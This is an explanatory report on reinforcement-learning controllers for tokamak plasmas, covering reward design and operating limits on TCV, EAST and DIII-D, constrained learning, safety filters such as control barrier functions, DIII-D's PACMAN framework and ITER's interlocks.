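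Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) were the first to train a magnetic controller this way and run it on a tokamak, as described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. The team came from the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne, which operates the TCV tokamak. Conventional designs use separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, position and shape. The team replaced these with one neural network that read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 control coils every tenth of a millisecond.

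The designers scored the controller from 0 to 1 on each target, such as the plasma current or a point on the plasma's edge, and combined the scores so that the worst had the most influence. A perfect second of control earned 100 points. If the coil current got too high or the edge safety factor too low, the episode ended with a large deduction.

The designers also penalised conditions that the simulator represented badly, a method they call learned-region avoidance. TCV's power supplies can stick at zero when a coil current changes direction and the controller commands too little voltage. The designers marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the controller learned to use a higher voltage when reversing a current. Such limits keep the controller within the range where its training is valid, even if the equipment could safely go further.

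To prepare the controller for plasmas that differed from the simulation, the team varied the plasma's pressure, current distribution and electrical resistance at random between episodes. They didn't give the controller these values, so it had to learn commands that worked across the whole range.

The controller transferred to TCV without further adjustment. In a one-second test that included stretching, moving and shrinking the plasma, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in shape and 620 amperes in plasma current, against a target of up to 150,000 amperes. The controller also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

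Training follows the reward literally. When the designers rewarded the controller only for keeping the plasma's position and current steady, it produced a rounder plasma, which has no vertical instability. This was safe but would have been useless for an experiment that needed a tall plasma.

Degrave and colleagues trained the controllers to avoid conditions that correspond to disruptions, but they say this does not guarantee that the plasma won't disrupt. For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as an interlock or a simpler fallback controller.

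### The EAST controller's rules

Adishchev and colleagues publish the full list of rewards and termination conditions for their EAST controller, which has run only in simulation. The controller starts with a small round plasma touching the inner wall and raises the current in it. It then has to form a diverted plasma, whose edge the magnetic field keeps away from the wall. The boundary of a diverted plasma passes through one or more X-points, where the field lines appear to cross, and this controller has to form two. Every millisecond it chooses nine changes in coil current and one change in the gas supply.

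The coil rating of 12,500 amperes limits the currents the controller can command during training. One component of the reward also falls from 1 at 95 per cent of the rating, or 11,875 amperes, to 0.05 at 100 per cent. The reward therefore favours keeping the largest current below 11,875 amperes, and the controller did so in the three example runs.

Other limits end the episode:

| Quantity | The episode ends if |
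|---|---|
| Edge safety factor | it falls below 2 |
| Minor radius | it falls below 0.2 metres |
| Plasma current | it is more than 50,000 amperes from its target |
| Plasma boundary | any of eight points is more than 0.2 metres from its target |
| Spread of solenoid currents | it grows by more than 9,500 amperes |

The solenoid spread also has a reward component, so the controller gets a signal well before the episode ends. Most components have the form

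r = 1 / (1 + (d/γ)²),

where d is the error and γ is the error at which the component is worth one half. For the solenoid spread, γ is 9,000 amperes. The spread grew by 3,500 to 4,600 amperes in the example runs, which gives a component of about 0.87 to 0.79.

The components then go into a weighted average called a smooth minimum:

R = Σ r e^(βr) / Σ e^(βr), with β = −5.

Because β is negative, components with lower scores get larger weights. Suppose the plasma current is close to its target and scores 0.9, while the solenoid spread scores 0.3. Their weights are proportional to e^(−4.5), or 0.011, and e^(−1.5), or 0.223. The lower component gets 95 per cent of the total weight, so the reward is about 0.33, compared with 0.6 for a plain mean.

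Suppose the controller could raise the current score to 1.0 by letting the spread score fall to 0.25. The plain mean would rise to 0.625, so training on it would encourage the exchange. The smooth minimum would fall to 0.27. Raising the spread score to 0.4 instead, with the current score unchanged, would raise the smooth minimum to 0.44. With the smooth minimum, the controller gains most by improving its lowest score and can't easily make up for a low score on one limit with high scores on others.

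The formula can give the controller a small incentive to reduce its safety margins. Once a component is more than 0.2 above the combined reward, raising it further slightly lowers that reward, because the component's weight shrinks faster than its value grows. For example, if the coil-current component is 1.0 and the only other component is 0.5, the reward is 0.54. If the coil-current component drops to 0.8, the reward rises to 0.55, so the controller would gain by using up some of its coil margin, even if that did nothing for the plasma. Designers can remove this incentive by using a formula whose result never falls when a component improves, such as the geometric mean.

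A strong emphasis on the worst component can also make learning harder because, as Tracey and colleagues explain, the controller then gets little credit for progress on anything else, even when that progress would lead to a solution. In one of their simulated tasks, which required bringing two X-points together, the controller typically failed to form the right shape when they demanded high X-point accuracy from the start. Training with the looser reward first and tightening it afterwards reduced the X-point error by 57 per cent. Experts with a strict limit may therefore do better to introduce it in stages and check the finished controller against the final limit.

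### What the EAST reward leaves out

Adishchev and colleagues give the controller one point per step for a diverted plasma, added outside the smooth minimum, because it could otherwise earn a comfortable reward by holding the plasma against the wall and never attempting the transition. But the smooth minimum can't exceed 1, so the bonus is worth at least as much as all the other components together. Around the transition, the controller stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. The researchers suggest that the elongated shape made the transition smoother and the plasma more stable. Even so, only the action bounds and termination conditions firmly restrained the controller while it was pursuing the bonus.

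The EAST controller also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per millisecond, so a reward 300 milliseconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its value. This matters little for the fast coils, but the density responds slowly to gas, so a bad gas command could cause trouble too late to have much effect on what the controller learned.

Some quantities are missing from the rules. No component or termination condition enforces the Greenwald density limit. That does little harm in this study, where the high-density example reached only 0.36 of the limit, but it would matter if someone raised the density targets. The safety factor at the centre of the plasma also has no limit, and it settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in all three example runs. In real tokamaks, a central value below 1 usually leads to repeated collapses of the core temperature. A specialist reviewing these rules should therefore check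 for missing quantities as well as the thresholds.

### Avoiding tearing modes on DIII-D

Engineers can write down limits on coil currents and plasma shape, but nobody has a simple formula for when a tearing mode will start. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned predictor instead. It uses the plasma's profiles and the planned actuator settings to estimate what the normalised pressure β_N and the "tearability" T will be in 25 milliseconds. T ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that a tearing mode is more likely.

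The reward was

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

where k is a threshold that the researchers chose. With k = 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.3 earns 2.3 points at a tearability of 0.49 and −0.01 at 0.51. No increase in pressure can make up for crossing the threshold, whereas a weighted sum of pressure and tearability would allow that exchange. Below the threshold, lower tearability earns nothing extra, so the controller has every reason to operate just under it. Any safety margin has to be in the choice of k.

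The controller adjusted the total beam power and the plasma's upper triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped its upper half is. Conventional software calculated the coil currents and the power of each beam. The team ran the experiment under conditions similar to those planned for ITER, with a low edge safety factor and little twisting force from the beams. Tearing modes often cause disruptions under these conditions.

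| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Conventional, target β_N of 2.3 | Tearing mode at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 seconds |
| Conventional, target β_N of 1.7 | Stable, at lower pressure |
| AI, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end of the main phase |
| AI, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, but with tearability near 0.7 for much of the pulse |
| AI, k = 0.2 | Sudden instability at 5.5 seconds, then disruption |

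The most cautious setting, k = 0.2, failed to prevent a disruption. The controller kept cutting the beam power and often reached the minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement mode. The model could forecast the final instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller requested less power, but the power was already at the minimum, which the researchers had not included in the training. The cautious setting and the minimum were each sensible, but together they left the controller too little room to act.

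In another AI-controlled pulse, the team added microwave heating. The machine lost control of the plasma current, and the plasma eventually disrupted. Seo and colleagues say this loss of control was not directly related to the AI.

These results support the method but come from only a few pulses. Seo and colleagues also report that tearability stayed just below the threshold at k = 0.5, and that in tests on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the controller lowered tearability in 98.6 per cent of the unstable ones. Both figures come from the same kind of learned model that supplied the reward during training, so they show that the controller learned what it was trained to do, but not that the model's estimates were right. The stronger evidence is that two of the AI-controlled plasmas reached the end of the main phase without a disruptive tearing mode.

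### Limits as explicit constraints

When a limit is part of the reward, somebody has to choose the penalty for violating it. Physicists can usually give a limit in amperes or degrees more confidently than they can choose a penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify how much violation they will accept, and the algorithm sets the penalty. *Design Optimization of Nuclear Fusion Reactor through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this approach to search for reactor designs, and the same mathematics applies to a controller.

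Let π be the controller's policy, the rule by which it turns measurements into commands. J_R is the expected total reward and J_C the expected total cost of violations. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable average cost. The usual way to solve it is to combine the reward and the constraint in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − α), with λ ≥ 0.

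The multiplier λ is the price of a violation. Training improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − α)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that α is 0.01, η is 10 and the simulated cost is 0.05. The price then rises by 0.4, and it keeps rising at each update until violations are rare enough. If the cost falls below 0.01, the price comes down again, so the controller doesn't become more cautious than the experts asked.

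*Constraints as Rewards* (2025), a robotics paper, takes the idea further and proposes describing a robot's whole task through constraints, so that nobody has to balance the objectives by hand. The TCV, EAST and DIII-D controllers instead use rewards for their operating limits, together with action bounds or termination conditions.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) tests a constrained method on a tokamak benchmark. The method must make the plasma's pressure and current distribution follow their targets while keeping the safety factor near the plasma's edge above a minimum. Its training data came from an earlier reinforcement-learning model, and in 71 per cent of the samples the safety factor fell below that minimum. The new method kept it above the minimum throughout the tests and tracked the targets better than any other method that did so. At least on a benchmark, a method can therefore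 learn to respect a limit from examples that mostly violate it.

### Why a trained controller can still cross a limit

A constraint on expected cost permits rare, severe violations. Suppose the cost is the time a surface spends above its heat limit, and experts allow an average of 0.01 seconds per pulse. One controller exceeds the limit for 0.01 seconds in every pulse. Another exceeds it for one second in one pulse out of 100. Both satisfy the constraint, but by the square-root rule for wall heating, the one-second violation raises the temperature ten times as much, which may be enough to melt the surface.

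An average can also hide poor performance in part of the operating range. For example, the EAST controller's failures in a test of 1,024 scenarios were concentrated at high plasma current. Designers can constrain the worst few per cent of episodes instead of the average, or set α to zero. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions the simulator generates, and training finds only an approximate solution.

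The simulator may also be wrong. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked their simulator by running it with the same conventional controller that had run on the machine. For one pulse, the simulated plasma moved wildly or escaped control, although the real plasma had only oscillated. The simulation matched the experiment after the team multiplied the simulated position signal by 2.3 and added noise. Another pulse needed a factor of 2.6. If the right correction changes from pulse to pulse, a limit that holds in simulation needs a generous margin on the machine.

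In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), the controller learned from recorded data how to control the plasma's rotation. On DIII-D, the plasma followed its targets but with a persistent error. When the researchers simulated the same pulse, the actuators moved in similar directions but by quite different amounts. They attribute the difference mainly to the measured profiles, which came from different software in the simulation and the experiment. A persistent error is dangerous near a limit, because a quantity that stays 5 per cent above its target will always exceed a limit set 3 per cent above that target.

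The hardest conditions to guard against are those that nobody included in the training. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan how to end a pulse, with limits on the Greenwald fraction, safety factor, pressure and vertical growth rate. Operators then programmed the plan into TCV. In pulse 81751, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan. The vertical growth rate increased about tenfold, and the plasma moved into the wall. The plan had looked safe because the simulation assumed perfect control of the gap.

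The researchers then added random gap errors to the training. The new plan kept the plasma wider, which brought it closer to the stabilising outer wall. A later pulse had similar gap errors but no jump in growth rate, even though its plasma was taller, which normally makes vertical control harder. This suggests that training can make a plan robust to an error that researchers know to include.

### When learned control is worth the trouble

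The case for learned control is strongest where conventional methods need a great deal of work or lack a good model. Degrave and colleagues produced the two-plasma configuration mainly by changing the reward and the starting conditions. They say existing methods could probably have stabilised it too, but only after extensive work on new estimators and controller settings.

Raising the pressure can make a tearing mode more likely in one plasma and less likely in another. A simple rule that lowers the pressure by cutting beam power whenever the risk rises would therefore sometimes increase the risk. A controller that has learned from many plasmas can choose correctly whether to raise or lower the pressure, if the model it trained on is accurate.

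*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a learned controller that takes raw magnetic signals instead of waiting for other software to reconstruct the plasma's shape. This simplifies the control loop, but a safety check on the distance between the plasma and the wall would still need the reconstruction.

Supporters of conventional control can reply that it is often more accurate and easier to analyse. Engineers routinely calculate how much delay or model error a linear controller can tolerate before it becomes unstable, at least near the conditions it was designed for. Degrave and colleagues leave a comparable analysis of their network to future work. Adishchev and colleagues concede that a conventional controller can outperform theirs in real-time use. Wang and colleagues found their optimised plans fairly simple and suggest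 that a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones.

In one of the more direct comparisons, Xing and colleagues simulated moving the plasma up by 5 centimetres and back, using the same plasma model, noise and voltage limits for every controller. The conventional PID controller responds to the position error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) calculates its response from a simplified model of the plasma. The team also tested versions of the LQR and the learned controller with an added integral term, which corrects persistent errors.

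| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Error, weighted towards later times (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never | 96.1 | 37.7 V |
| Learned | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.2 | 36.8 V |
| Learned with integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

The basic learned controller settled faster than the PID controller and used less voltage, but its weighted error was twice as large. The LQR did worst, so an inaccurate model can harm a conventional design as well. Adding a standard feature of conventional control to the learned controller gave the best tracking. Tracey and colleagues made a similar change to TCV's controller by giving it the average past error in plasma current, which greatly reduced its persistent error in simulation.

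On EXL-50U itself, the learned controller ran in more than ten pulses and held the plasma steady while active. In seven representative pulses it was about as accurate as the PID controller, usually within 1 to 5 millimetres, and used less coil effort. The machine needs better vertical control, since 38 per cent of pulses in one series of 251 disrupted, and vertical displacement caused 77 per cent of those disruptions. Diverted plasmas also commonly oscillate by about 5 centimetres under PID control. Matching PID's accuracy is not yet evidence that learned control would prevent these failures.

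Designers can use different methods for different control tasks on the same machine. In the EAST study, a conventional controller handles the fast vertical correction, and the learned one handles the slower changes in current, shape and density. In the tearing-avoidance experiment on DIII-D, conventional software likewise controlled the individual coils and beams.

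## Checking every command before it reaches the machine

Training makes a controller tend to respect its limits, but nothing inside the network prevents it from crossing them. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a learned controller that kept the plasma's current and position steady on EXL-50U. Its developers trained it without hard limits on coil current or voltage, and they acknowledge that it needs a fallback controller and an interlock to protect the device.

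A safety filter sits between the controller and the equipment and passes, changes or rejects each proposed command. The simplest filters need only a permitted range, while the most elaborate need a fast simulation of the plasma.

| Filter | Information it needs | Guarantee, if its assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound | The permitted range of a command | Each command stays in its range |
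| Rate limit | The previous command and the largest permitted change | Commands never jump |
| Projection | Limits that apply to several commands together | The combination of commands is allowed |
| Control barrier function | A measurement of the protected quantity and a model of how it responds | The quantity itself stays within its limit |
| Forward simulation | A model of the plasma's behaviour for some time ahead | A safe way out always exists |

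### Fixed bounds and rate limits

A fixed bound replaces any command outside the permitted range with the nearest end of that range:

u_safe = min(u_max, max(u_min, u)).

If the range is right and the code runs, no command can leave the range, whatever the network outputs. But limiting a coil's voltage does not limit its current. The voltage determines how fast the current changes, and a superconducting coil has almost no resistance, so even a small steady voltage keeps raising the current. *Praxist* sets hard limits on the size and rate of change of all 12 simulated coil voltages, yet exceeding a coil limit is still one of the failures that can end a run.

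Bounds are more useful when the network outputs a quantity that engineers have a rating for. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, the network on TCV outputs target currents for the shaping coils, and conventional controllers calculate the voltages. Engineers can compare a target current directly with the coil's rating. The conventional controllers also still control the plasma's position and total current, so the network does not handle the machine's most basic functions.

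Limiting the requested coil current does not strictly limit the actual current. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* (2026) describes a simulator with a virtual plasma control system that limits how fast each requested coil current may change and can then clip the request to a maximum. But in the published equations, part of the voltage calculation uses the requested rate of change from before the clipping. That part keeps pushing the current up after the request reaches its maximum, until a feedback term counteracts it. With a requested rise of 5 kiloamperes (kA) a second and simple proportional feedback with a gain of 50 per second, the current could settle about 100 amperes above the maximum.

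A rate limit restricts how much a command can change in one control cycle. On HL-3 the limit is 20 volts per millisecond, so a single extreme output from the network has little effect. The limit also slows legitimate corrections. A power supply would need 50 milliseconds to change by 1,000 volts, which is far too long to stop a vertical displacement.

Rate limits and fixed bounds can also conflict. Suppose a fault lowers the maximum voltage on a coil from 900 to 500 volts while the coil is at 900. If the rate limit is 20 volts per millisecond, the voltage takes 20 milliseconds to come down to the new maximum. Until then, the software must break one of the limits, and the one it applies last takes priority. The FreeGSNKE tool applies the rate limit last for voltages and the fixed bound last for currents. Engineers should choose this order deliberately, because it determines which limit the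 software breaks during a fault.

### The nearest allowed command

Some limits apply to several commands at once. Suppose two heating beams may together deliver at most 9 megawatts, and a controller requests 6 from one and 5 from the other. Each request may be within its own range, but the total is 11. A projection filter chooses the allowed combination closest to the request by solving

minimise ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to the limits.

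Here the filter takes 1 megawatt from each beam and sends 5 and 4 megawatts. If the second beam matters more to the experiment, engineers can weight changes to it three times as heavily, and the filter sends 4.5 megawatts to each. They have to choose the weights carefully when the commands have different units, because an unweighted formula treats a change of one ampere as equal to a change of one megawatt.

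The guarantee holds only if at least one combination satisfies every limit. For example, if the plasma needs at least 4 megawatts to stay in its high-confinement mode but a pressure limit allows only 3, the filter cannot satisfy both limits, and someone must have decided in advance which one to relax.

The filter also has to finish its calculation on time. When the limits are linear inequalities, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. One controller on DIII-D takes up to 10 milliseconds to solve a quadratic program, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. That is fast enough to control heating and gas, but about 100 times too slow for a magnetic controller like TCV's, which acts every tenth of a millisecond. A filter with a single limit can instead use an explicit formula, which takes almost no time.

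### Control barrier functions

A fixed bound on a measured current acts only when the current reaches its limit, while a control barrier function starts slowing the current's approach to that limit earlier.

The idea goes back to a theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which says that a system stays inside a region if it never moves outwards at the edge. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a version for controllers, intended for use in cars. Their version extends Nagumo's condition from the edge to the whole region, so the system has to slow down as it approaches the edge.

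Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. Engineers first choose a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h may not fall at all. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the controller's request, as a projection filter does.

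If the system starts inside the region, it stays there, and the same condition brings it back if something pushes it out. The proof assumes that the model of the system is exact, that h and the controller are smooth enough, and that some available command satisfies the condition in every state.

Consider a coil with a rating of 12.5 kA that is carrying 12.0 kA. Let I be the current and u its rate of change, which the controller is assumed to set directly, so dI/dt = u. The natural choice is h = 12.5 − I, the remaining headroom, and the simplest α is multiplication by a constant. The condition becomes

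u ≤ α(12.5 − I).

With α = 10 per second, the filter allows 10 × 0.5 = 5 kA a second. If the controller commands 20 kA a second, the filter reduces it to 5 kA a second. The filter lowers this limit as the current rises, so the current approaches 12.5 kA without crossing it. A fixed bound allows the full 20 kA a second until the current reaches the rating.

| Time | Current with fixed bound | Current with barrier |
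|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 12.00 kA | 12.00 kA |
| 10 ms | 12.20 kA | 12.05 kA |
| 25 ms | 12.50 kA | 12.11 kA |
| 100 ms | 12.50 kA, if the rise stopped instantly | 12.32 kA |
| 300 ms | 12.50 kA, if the rise stopped instantly | 12.48 kA |

No real power supply stops the current instantly. If the supply takes 5 milliseconds to respond, the current under the fixed bound overshoots to 12.6 kA. Under the barrier, the same delay causes no overshoot because the current is already rising slowly when it nears the limit. In this example, the current can overshoot only if the delay exceeds 1/(eα), or about 37 milliseconds, where e is about 2.718.

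A larger α allows faster operation near the limit but tolerates less delay. With α = 100, the filter would allow a request for 20 kA a second until the current reached 12.3 kA, but a 4-millisecond delay would be enough to cause overshoot. With α = 10, it would start reducing the same request at 10.5 kA. Adishchev and colleagues simulated EAST, whose coils have this rating, and the largest current was 11.1 kA. At that current, the filter with α = 10 would still allow a rise of 14 kA a second, so it would interfere only with very fast changes.

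### A wrong model or a weak actuator

The coil example assumes that only the controller changes the current. In a tokamak, a falling plasma current also induces currents in nearby coils. If this adds 2 kA a second that the model leaves out, the real rate of change is u + 2. The current then keeps rising until the filter lowers u to −2, which happens at 12.7 kA, 0.2 kA above the rating. It stays above the rating because the disturbance cancels the filter's correction.

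If the coil responds 30 per cent more strongly than the model predicts, the current approaches the limit faster but still levels off at 12.5 kA, because the permitted rate falls to zero there. A sensor that reads 2 per cent low does more harm, because the filter lets the current rise until the reading is 12.5 kA, when the true value is about 12.76 kA.

Engineers can protect against a disturbance if they know how large it can get. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems that deviate from their model. In the coil example, subtracting 2 kA a second from the permitted rate keeps the current below 12.5 kA even with the disturbance. Without the disturbance, however, the filter stops the current at 12.3 kA, so operators lose 0.2 kA of usable range.

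A weak actuator causes a different failure. Suppose the plasma pushes the coil current up by 8 kA a second, the filter's model includes this, and the power supply can lower the current by at most 5 kA a second. The condition is now u + 8 ≤ 10(12.5 − I). At 12.2 kA, it requires u to be −5, which is the supply's limit. Above 12.2 kA, no available command satisfies the condition. The current keeps rising by at least 3 kA a second and crosses the rating within 100 milliseconds, even though the model and the software are correct.

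*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) covers this kind of conflict between safety conditions and actuator limits. For linear systems with straight-line limits, it provides tests that show in advance where the filter will always have an allowed command. Plasmas are not linear, so engineers could apply such tests only near a particular operating point. They could also keep extra headroom in reserve, and 0.15 kA is enough if the push of 8 kA a second never lasts longer than 50 milliseconds.

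Plasma position is harder to protect than coil current, because the voltage changes the current, the current changes the magnetic field, and the field moves the plasma. A barrier on position alone doesn't restrict the voltage, because the voltage has no immediate effect on how fast the plasma is moving. High-order barrier functions constrain the plasma's speed as well as its position, much as a driver has to start braking before reaching an obstacle. The filter then needs a more detailed model, and its guarantee depends more on that model.

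The EXL-50U controller shows how such a model can mislead. It learned to rely heavily on one set of coils and hardly use another, which reduced unnecessary coil activity. The developers warn that this could reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance plasmas. Their training model represents the plasma's current and position but not changes in its shape, so it can't fully capture this risk. A barrier function that used the same model would have the same weakness. Separate limits on each coil would not help either, because every current could stay within its rating while the stability margin shrank.

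### Simulating ahead

A predictive safety filter checks where a command would lead over a longer period. It usually works as follows:

1. Simulate the proposed command for one time step.
2. Search for a backup plan, a sequence of further commands that respects every limit and ends in a condition the machine can hold safely.
3. If there is such a plan, send the command and store the plan.
4. If there isn't, send the nearest command that has a backup plan or, if none does, the next step of the stored plan.

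The stored plan guarantees that every command the filter sends leaves the machine with at least one safe way out, provided that the simulation is accurate and the final condition really is safe. On a tokamak, that condition might be a plasma with lower current and pressure, or the end of a controlled shutdown. Researchers have applied these filters to car racing, and *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

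This filter can handle limits that a simple barrier can't, such as a limit on density when the density responds slowly to gas and the plasma current is falling, but simulating a plasma fast enough is difficult. *The FreeGSNKE Pulse Design Tool (FPDT)* recommends a time step five to ten times shorter than a vertical displacement's growth time. If that growth time is 2 milliseconds, looking 200 milliseconds ahead takes 500 to 1,000 steps, and the filter has to repeat them for each backup plan it considers.

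The tool has two faster modes that treat the plasma's response as linear and update this approximation when the plasma has changed enough. Their accuracy depends on how often they update. Users also have to specify in advance how the plasma's resistivity and its pressure and current profiles will change, because the tool doesn't calculate these. A filter would have to predict them, and its predictions would probably be least accurate when something unexpected was happening.

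Controllers that use a simulation to optimise their commands have already run on TCV. According to *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, the model they use is a linear approximation near the target plasma shape. That may be adequate for normal control, but the model's accuracy matters most for a safety filter when the plasma has moved far from its target.

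### PACMAN on DIII-D

The machine-learning framework in DIII-D's control software is called PACMAN, short for "Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning". The journal *Nuclear Fusion* published the paper about it in July 2026. PACMAN relies mainly on the simplest filters, combined with checks on the data, and it has four blocks that run in order:

| Block | Main job | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
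| Input | Collects measurements and checks them for errors | Flags the bad measurement |
| Model | Runs the machine-learning models | Normally doesn't run a model whose inputs have failed |
| Controller | Turns predictions into requests for heating, gas or coils | Issues no command if an input or model has an error |
| Output | Resolves conflicts, applies final bounds and sends commands | Sends nothing if two controllers conflict |

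Data moves only forwards, and models or controllers in the same block can't exchange data. This makes errors easier to trace and would let the models run in parallel in future. Developers who want two controllers to cooperate have to combine them into one.

The input block checks for measurements that are missing, old or physically impossible. For example, it verifies that temperatures are above zero, that the latest data has a recent timestamp, and that the software reconstructing the plasma's shape has reached a solution. These checks would catch a dead sensor but not a plausible error, such as a density reading that is 10 per cent too low.

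The output block sets minimum and maximum values for gas valve voltages, beam power and microwave power. It also limits mirror angles and the currents in the coils that make small adjustments to the field. The lower-level software that receives PACMAN's requests also enforces many of these limits. A mistake in one copy does less harm because a command has to pass both, but engineers need to update both copies when a limit changes, or the looser one no longer serves as a backup.

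The developers write that the final bounds guarantee that "no bad actuator commands will be executed", which is true only if "bad" means outside the permitted range. A beam power within its bounds can still push a plasma into an instability, as happened in some pulses during Seo and colleagues' tearing-mode experiments.

The paper describes five experiments:

| Task | Equipment under control | Time to run the model |
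|---|---|---|
| Controlling pressure and an internal transport barrier | Neutral beams and microwaves | 0.8 ms |
| Avoiding tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Predicting edge bursts | None directly | 0.2 ms |
| Suppressing Alfvén eigenmodes | Neutral beams | 0.65 ms |
| Controlling plasma profiles | Neutral beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

In the first experiment, a reinforcement-learning controller chose the heating powers, subject only to hard-coded bounds. It had to follow a pressure target and create an internal transport barrier, a region inside the plasma that slows the escape of heat. One network identified the barrier's state, and the result determined which of three other networks set the powers. The full cycle took 50 milliseconds.

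The tearing-mode controller used the stepped risk thresholds to redirect the microwaves. The edge-burst predictor, which had no actuator of its own, sent its estimate to a separate algorithm. Researchers could test this connection without waiting for a burst by replacing the estimate with an artificial signal and checking how the algorithm responded.

Alfvén eigenmodes are waves that fast particles can drive in the plasma. A network estimated their strength, and a conventional rule changed the beam power in proportion to the difference between that estimate and a target. The controller kept the power between a minimum and a maximum and limited how fast it could change. In the last experiment, a network translated the plasma's profiles into a simpler form, and an optimiser chose the heating and gas within the hardware limits. This system accurately controlled the density and rotation at 33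 points across the plasma.

These experiments show that very different AI components can run behind the same checks. They are weaker evidence of how well the checks work, because the paper doesn't report how often PACMAN withheld or clipped a command, or describe any tests with deliberate sensor faults.

Keeping the checks outside the models still has a practical advantage, because the models can change quickly. SciTechDaily quotes Andy Rothstein, one of the lead developers, as saying that the first model took months to install and the second a couple of days, and that researchers could retrain a model and install the new version a week later. If the limits existed only inside the models, engineers would have to recheck them after each change.

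### When sending nothing is dangerous

When something goes wrong, PACMAN usually sends no command, but its developers acknowledge that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". Suppose the plasma current is falling, which lowers the density limit, so a controller is reducing the gas supply. If the temperature sensor fails and the controller stops issuing commands, the plasma may cross the density limit even though every component follows its rules. A slightly wrong gas command would probably have been safer.

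Conflicts between controllers raise the same problem. If one controller requests 8 megawatts of beam power and another requests 5, PACMAN sends neither request and informs the operators. Its developers call this naive and suggest letting one controller set a base level while another makes small corrections. Always choosing the lower power would not be a safe rule, because too little heating can also destabilise a plasma.

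A filter that rejects a command needs a safe alternative, such as a conventional controller or a planned shutdown. The developers suggest adding shutdown sequences as a future default.

PACMAN is also too slow to protect against some events. Rothstein says a full cycle typically takes about 20 milliseconds. The developers consider PACMAN unsuitable for vertical displacement events, which can be over before it sends its next command. A machine therefore needs a separate, faster loop for vertical control, with its own limits, and an AI component in PACMAN should not be able to disable that loop.

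### Interlocks at ITER

A safety filter usually shares a computer, sensors and settings with the controller it checks. If that computer freezes, the filter stops too. The filter also can't control faults elsewhere in the plant, such as a magnet losing its superconductivity. An independent interlock covers these cases. ITER's interlocks protect against both component failures and incorrect operation of the machine (Grillot, 2025, *ITER*). Incorrect operation would include harmful commands from an AI controller.

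Engineers can also claim a much lower rate of dangerous failures for an interlock than for an ordinary controller, for which IEC 61508 allows no claim below 10⁻⁵ an hour. ITER (2016) gave a rate of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ an hour for its fast interlock controller, or roughly one dangerous failure in 8,600 years. With analogue inputs, the controller responded in 41 to 89 microseconds.

That failure rate is within the SIL 3 range, but the hardware missed another SIL 3 requirement. At least 90 per cent of its failures had to be either harmless or detectable by the system itself, but only 85.5 per cent were. ITER knew of no off-the-shelf SIL 3 product that could respond within a millisecond. Grillot listed continued work on the fast system's compliance with its integrity levels in 2025.

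Interlocks can damage the machine they protect. Vergara (2013) explains in *The ITER Interlock System* that the coils can withstand only a limited number of fast discharges, and that some "fail-safe" states are not very safe. ITER's designers therefore planned "soft" interlock actions, which the ordinary control system helps carry out, with "hard" interlocks always ready as a backup.

*Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that puts this into practice. When a fault allows some delay, the interlock starts a countdown and signals the plasma control system, which tries to end the pulse gently. If the pulse hasn't ended when the time runs out, the interlock discharges the coils, switches off the heating or triggers the disruption mitigation system.

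The prototype has a table of 42 stop codes and 32 protective actions, with a deadline for each combination. A new fault can shorten the time left for an action but never extend it. For example, if one fault sets a deadline of 20 seconds for discharging the coils, and a second fault three seconds later sets a deadline of 5 seconds, the time left drops from 17 seconds to 5. A third fault with a deadline of 10 seconds would not change it. A stop code stays active until the pulse has ended, so the control system can't cancel it by reporting that everything is fine.

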